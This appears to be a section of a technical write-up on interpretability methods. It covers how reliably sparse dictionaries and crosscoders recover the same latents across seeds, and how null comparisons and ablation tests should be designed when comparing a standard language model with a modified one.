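The number of exclusive latents a dictionary null produces depends on how reliably dictionaries find the same latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their random start. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of them. Comparing just two dictionaries would therefore leave about 4,100 of the 16,384 latents without a match, even though both dictionaries describe the same model.

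About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and the paper calls these stable. About 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Adding more dictionaries for the standard model would give the stable latents a match, but most of the unstable ones would still look exclusive to the modified model. A better test would also require a modified-only latent to recur in several dictionaries for the modified model.

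The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of dictionary. In BatchTopK dictionaries, 9.7% of latents were unstable, compared with 0.3% in L1 dictionaries of similar sparsity, although the L1 dictionaries explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). BatchTopK has the advantage of avoiding complete shrinkage in a crosscoder, but this does not apply when each model has its own dictionary.

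Unstable latents had little effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues more than compensated for the difference by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and next-token prediction. However, an average can hide a rare latent's strong effect on the few tokens where it is active, and a latent that the new architecture really did produce may well be rare.

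Unstable latents are not pure noise. The space they span has fewer effective dimensions than the space spanned by stable latents, and it is much the same from one dictionary to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the plane but divided it up differently, so individual latents for those 20 features recurred only about a quarter of the time. If a group of modified-only latents fails to recur, the researcher can therefore check whether the space they span recurs, and remove the activation's component in that space instead of removing one latent at a time. The controls would be other spaces of the same dimension that account for as much of the variance.

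The null comparison has to use dictionaries of the same size as those in the main comparison. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a feedforward block's output from its input. Only about 22,000 of the million latents in a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B recurred with another seed. A larger dictionary can therefore produce far more exclusive latents without finding many more reliable ones.

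The dictionaries also need enough training. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries on a small transformer for modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off after 20 passes through the data, but dictionaries with different seeds continued to grow more alike for over 1,000 passes. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the latents have settled.

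A related problem is that further training moves an existing dictionary's latents even if the model stays the same. This affects studies of fine-tuning, where researchers often start each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one and measure how far the latents move. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, describes a control in which the researcher continues training the base model's dictionary by the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model. Any movement is then due to retraining alone. The same control would suit a researcher who adapts a standard model's dictionary to a modified model, as Batra and colleagues did for models with added vision, but only if the standard dictionary can be used on the modified model.

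### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can match in direction and still differ in what happens when they are removed. Li measured the difference for image encoders, using dictionaries with different seeds. If $\delta$ is the change in the encoder's output from removing the original latent and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

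where the sums cover all the test images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but half as much gets exactly 0.25. A match with no effect gets 1, and one with an equally large effect in a perpendicular direction gets 2.

Li sampled 640 latents in each of three settings and compared each one with its match in four other dictionaries, for 2,560 pairs per setting.

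| Encoder and layer | Latents in dictionary | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

The controls show that the test is not too easy to pass. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second dictionary had random directions. None passed when Li kept the trained dictionaries but shuffled the matches between latents.

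Many pairs failed because the latents did not contribute the same thing to the activations in the first place. At the edited layer, the error depends on the cosine $c$ between the two directions, the cosine $\rho$ between the two latents' strengths across all tokens, and the ratio $r$ of their overall strengths:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With equal overall strengths and both cosines at 0.9, the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.81 = 0.38$, which is above the limit of 0.25, so a match can fail even when both cosines look good. Applying the limit to this error predicted the result of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting. Replacing the single match with several latents from the second dictionary hardly raised the pass rates, so split latents do not explain most of the failures.

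The test can work for language models with different architectures. The formula for $\epsilon_{\text{layer}}$ requires shared coordinates, but $\epsilon$ itself compares only outputs, and two language models with the same tokenizer produce logits for the same tokens. The researcher could use the change in logits as $\delta$, after adjusting for any general difference in logit scale. A failed match between models is informative only if matches between two dictionaries for the same model usually pass. If only 12% of latents passed between two dictionaries for the standard model, most latents would lack a counterpart with the same effect even when the architecture had not changed.

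### Stable latents that failed a causal test

A latent can recur across seeds and still have no special effect on the behaviour it seems to explain. Fujisawa and Kondo (2026), in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a copy trained on mathematics with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against one another. The training used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The latents specific to the trained model recurred across crosscoder seeds in a check meant to exclude simple word matches. But in 100 paired ablations, removing them did not affect the task detectably more than a random control of matched magnitude.

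The test could miss a modest effect. By the earlier sample-size formula, 100 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $2.8/\sqrt{100} = 0.28$ standard deviations. If the outcome is whether an answer is correct, and ablation and control lead to different outcomes on 20% of problems, the standard deviation is about 0.45. The test could then easily miss a difference of less than 12 percentage points.

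Fujisawa and Kondo then ran two null comparisons, with the base model on both sides. When both sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders they trained produced any exclusive latents. When each side received a different half of the data, the crosscoder produced 50 to 200 times as many exclusive latents as in the real comparison, between the base and trained models. These latents recurred across seeds about as reliably as those from the real comparison.

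The result with different halves follows from how a crosscoder works. Suppose a latent is active when side A is processing French. Side B is processing unrelated text at that moment, so its activations average out to nothing in particular:

$$\mathbf{d}^{B} \approx \frac{\sum f\,\mathbf{h}^{B}}{\sum f^2} \approx \mathbf{0}$$

where $\mathbf{h}^B$ is side B's activation minus its mean. The latent therefore looks exclusive to side A even though the same model is on both sides. This is an extreme case, since an ordinary comparison gives both models the same text, so the 50-to-200-fold figure does not estimate how many false latents a normal comparison contains. It does show that recurring across seeds can't rule out this cause.

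A milder version of this problem could occur between architectures. If a coding error shifts one model's activations by a token, or if one architecture represents the same information a token later, the two models' activations are no longer properly paired. A quick check is to shift the standard model's activations by one position and repeat the comparison.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* also found that stability did not guarantee a causal effect in a network that forecasts volatility from option prices. Five families of concepts recurred across seeds, but single latents from only one of them had a larger effect than matched random patches.

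### A study with the opposite conclusion

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, conclude that a compact set of latents mediates a trained behaviour. They used a crosscoder with latents reserved for each model to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. When they steered with one latent reserved for the trained model, the share of prompts on which that model named a suitable tool rose by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82).

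| | Fujisawa and Kondo | Shportko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Solving mathematics problems | Calling tools in a set format |
| Intervention | Ablation | Steering |
| Main control | Random, with matched magnitude | Latents reserved for the base model |
| Sample | 100 pairs | 40 prompts per setting |
| Null comparison | Base model on both sides | None |
| Result | No specific effect detected | Increase of 65 points |

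The two results are compatible because steering tests whether a latent can cause a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model depends on it. The best steering result triggered tool calls by multiplying the latent's strength by 32, which adds 31 times its normal contribution. This doesn't show that the trained model depends on the latent at its normal strength. The behaviours also differ, since a single latent that responds to the marker at the start of a tool call could plausibly trigger one, whereas solving a mathematics problem probably takes many latents.

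The tool-use study also has weaker controls. The latents reserved for the base model have no direction in the trained model, so steering with them could not have had an effect. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe this comparison as a check on their code. They did not test random latents of matched size. Steering with one latent from an ordinary crosscoder gave an increase of 47.5 points, and steering with 38 shared latents gave an increase of 62.5, so a latent does not have to be exclusive to increase tool use.

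Tool calls were also easy to trigger by less specific means. Just replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised the rate from 19% to 50% on average across 48 crosscoders. In one published example, the steered model invented a user request and then called a tool to answer it, which was scored as correct. The 65-point figure is the best result from many combinations of latents and strengths, and Shportko and colleagues note that they have not repeated it on new prompts.

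The researcher could test the tool-use latent directly by removing it from the trained model on new prompts and comparing the effect with that of removing other active latents of matched size. As a null, the researcher could repeat the reinforcement learning with another seed and compare the two trained models. Since both were trained with the same method, the method can't explain why a latent looks exclusive to one of them.

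### A null for causal effects

Exclusive latents from a seed null, which compares two standard models trained from different seeds, can also affect behaviour. If one model represents a subject with a latent that the other lacks, removing that latent may well change the first model's predictions. So if removing a modified-only latent has a larger effect than removing matched controls, this shows that the latent matters to the modified model, but exclusive latents with equally large effects may be common between two standard models.

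The researcher measures the excess effect of every exclusive latent in both comparisons and counts how many effects exceed each threshold. The numbers below are invented and continue the example of 800 and 910.

| Excess effect | Two standard models | Modified and standard model | Difference | Difference as a share of modified-only latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 800 | 910 | 110 | 12% |
| Above 0.01 nats | 200 | 280 | 80 | 29% |
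| Above 0.03 nats | 40 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Above 0.05 nats | 5 | 45 | 40 | 89% |

The causal test is informative here because only 12% of all modified-only latents are in excess of the null, compared with 89% of those with an effect above 0.05 nats. If the null had produced 40 latents above 0.05 nats, the excess would be only 5 out of 45, and a large effect would provide almost no evidence about the architecture.

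The comparison is valid only if an effect of 0.05 nats is equally unusual in both kinds of model. If the modified model is more sensitive to ablation in general, more of its latents will pass at every threshold, so the table is worth repeating with standardised effects.

The null needs several dictionary seeds too, because causal results vary between them. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used dictionary directions to correct an error in a model of galaxy images. The share of the error removed varied by up to 18.4 percentage points when only the dictionary's seed changed. All 15 dictionaries did better than a random direction of matched length, but a comparison using one seed could have ranked them in almost any order.

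A large effect may also not be specific to the change under study. When Chen, Le and colleagues removed the latents whose connections had changed most during fine-tuning, the average effect was 12 times that of a matched random control. But their test of whether this effect was specific to the fine-tuned stage gave the opposite of the expected result at two of three settings, and the third setting failed a quality check. They therefore claim only that fine-tuning changed the pattern of activity, not that it changed the mechanism.
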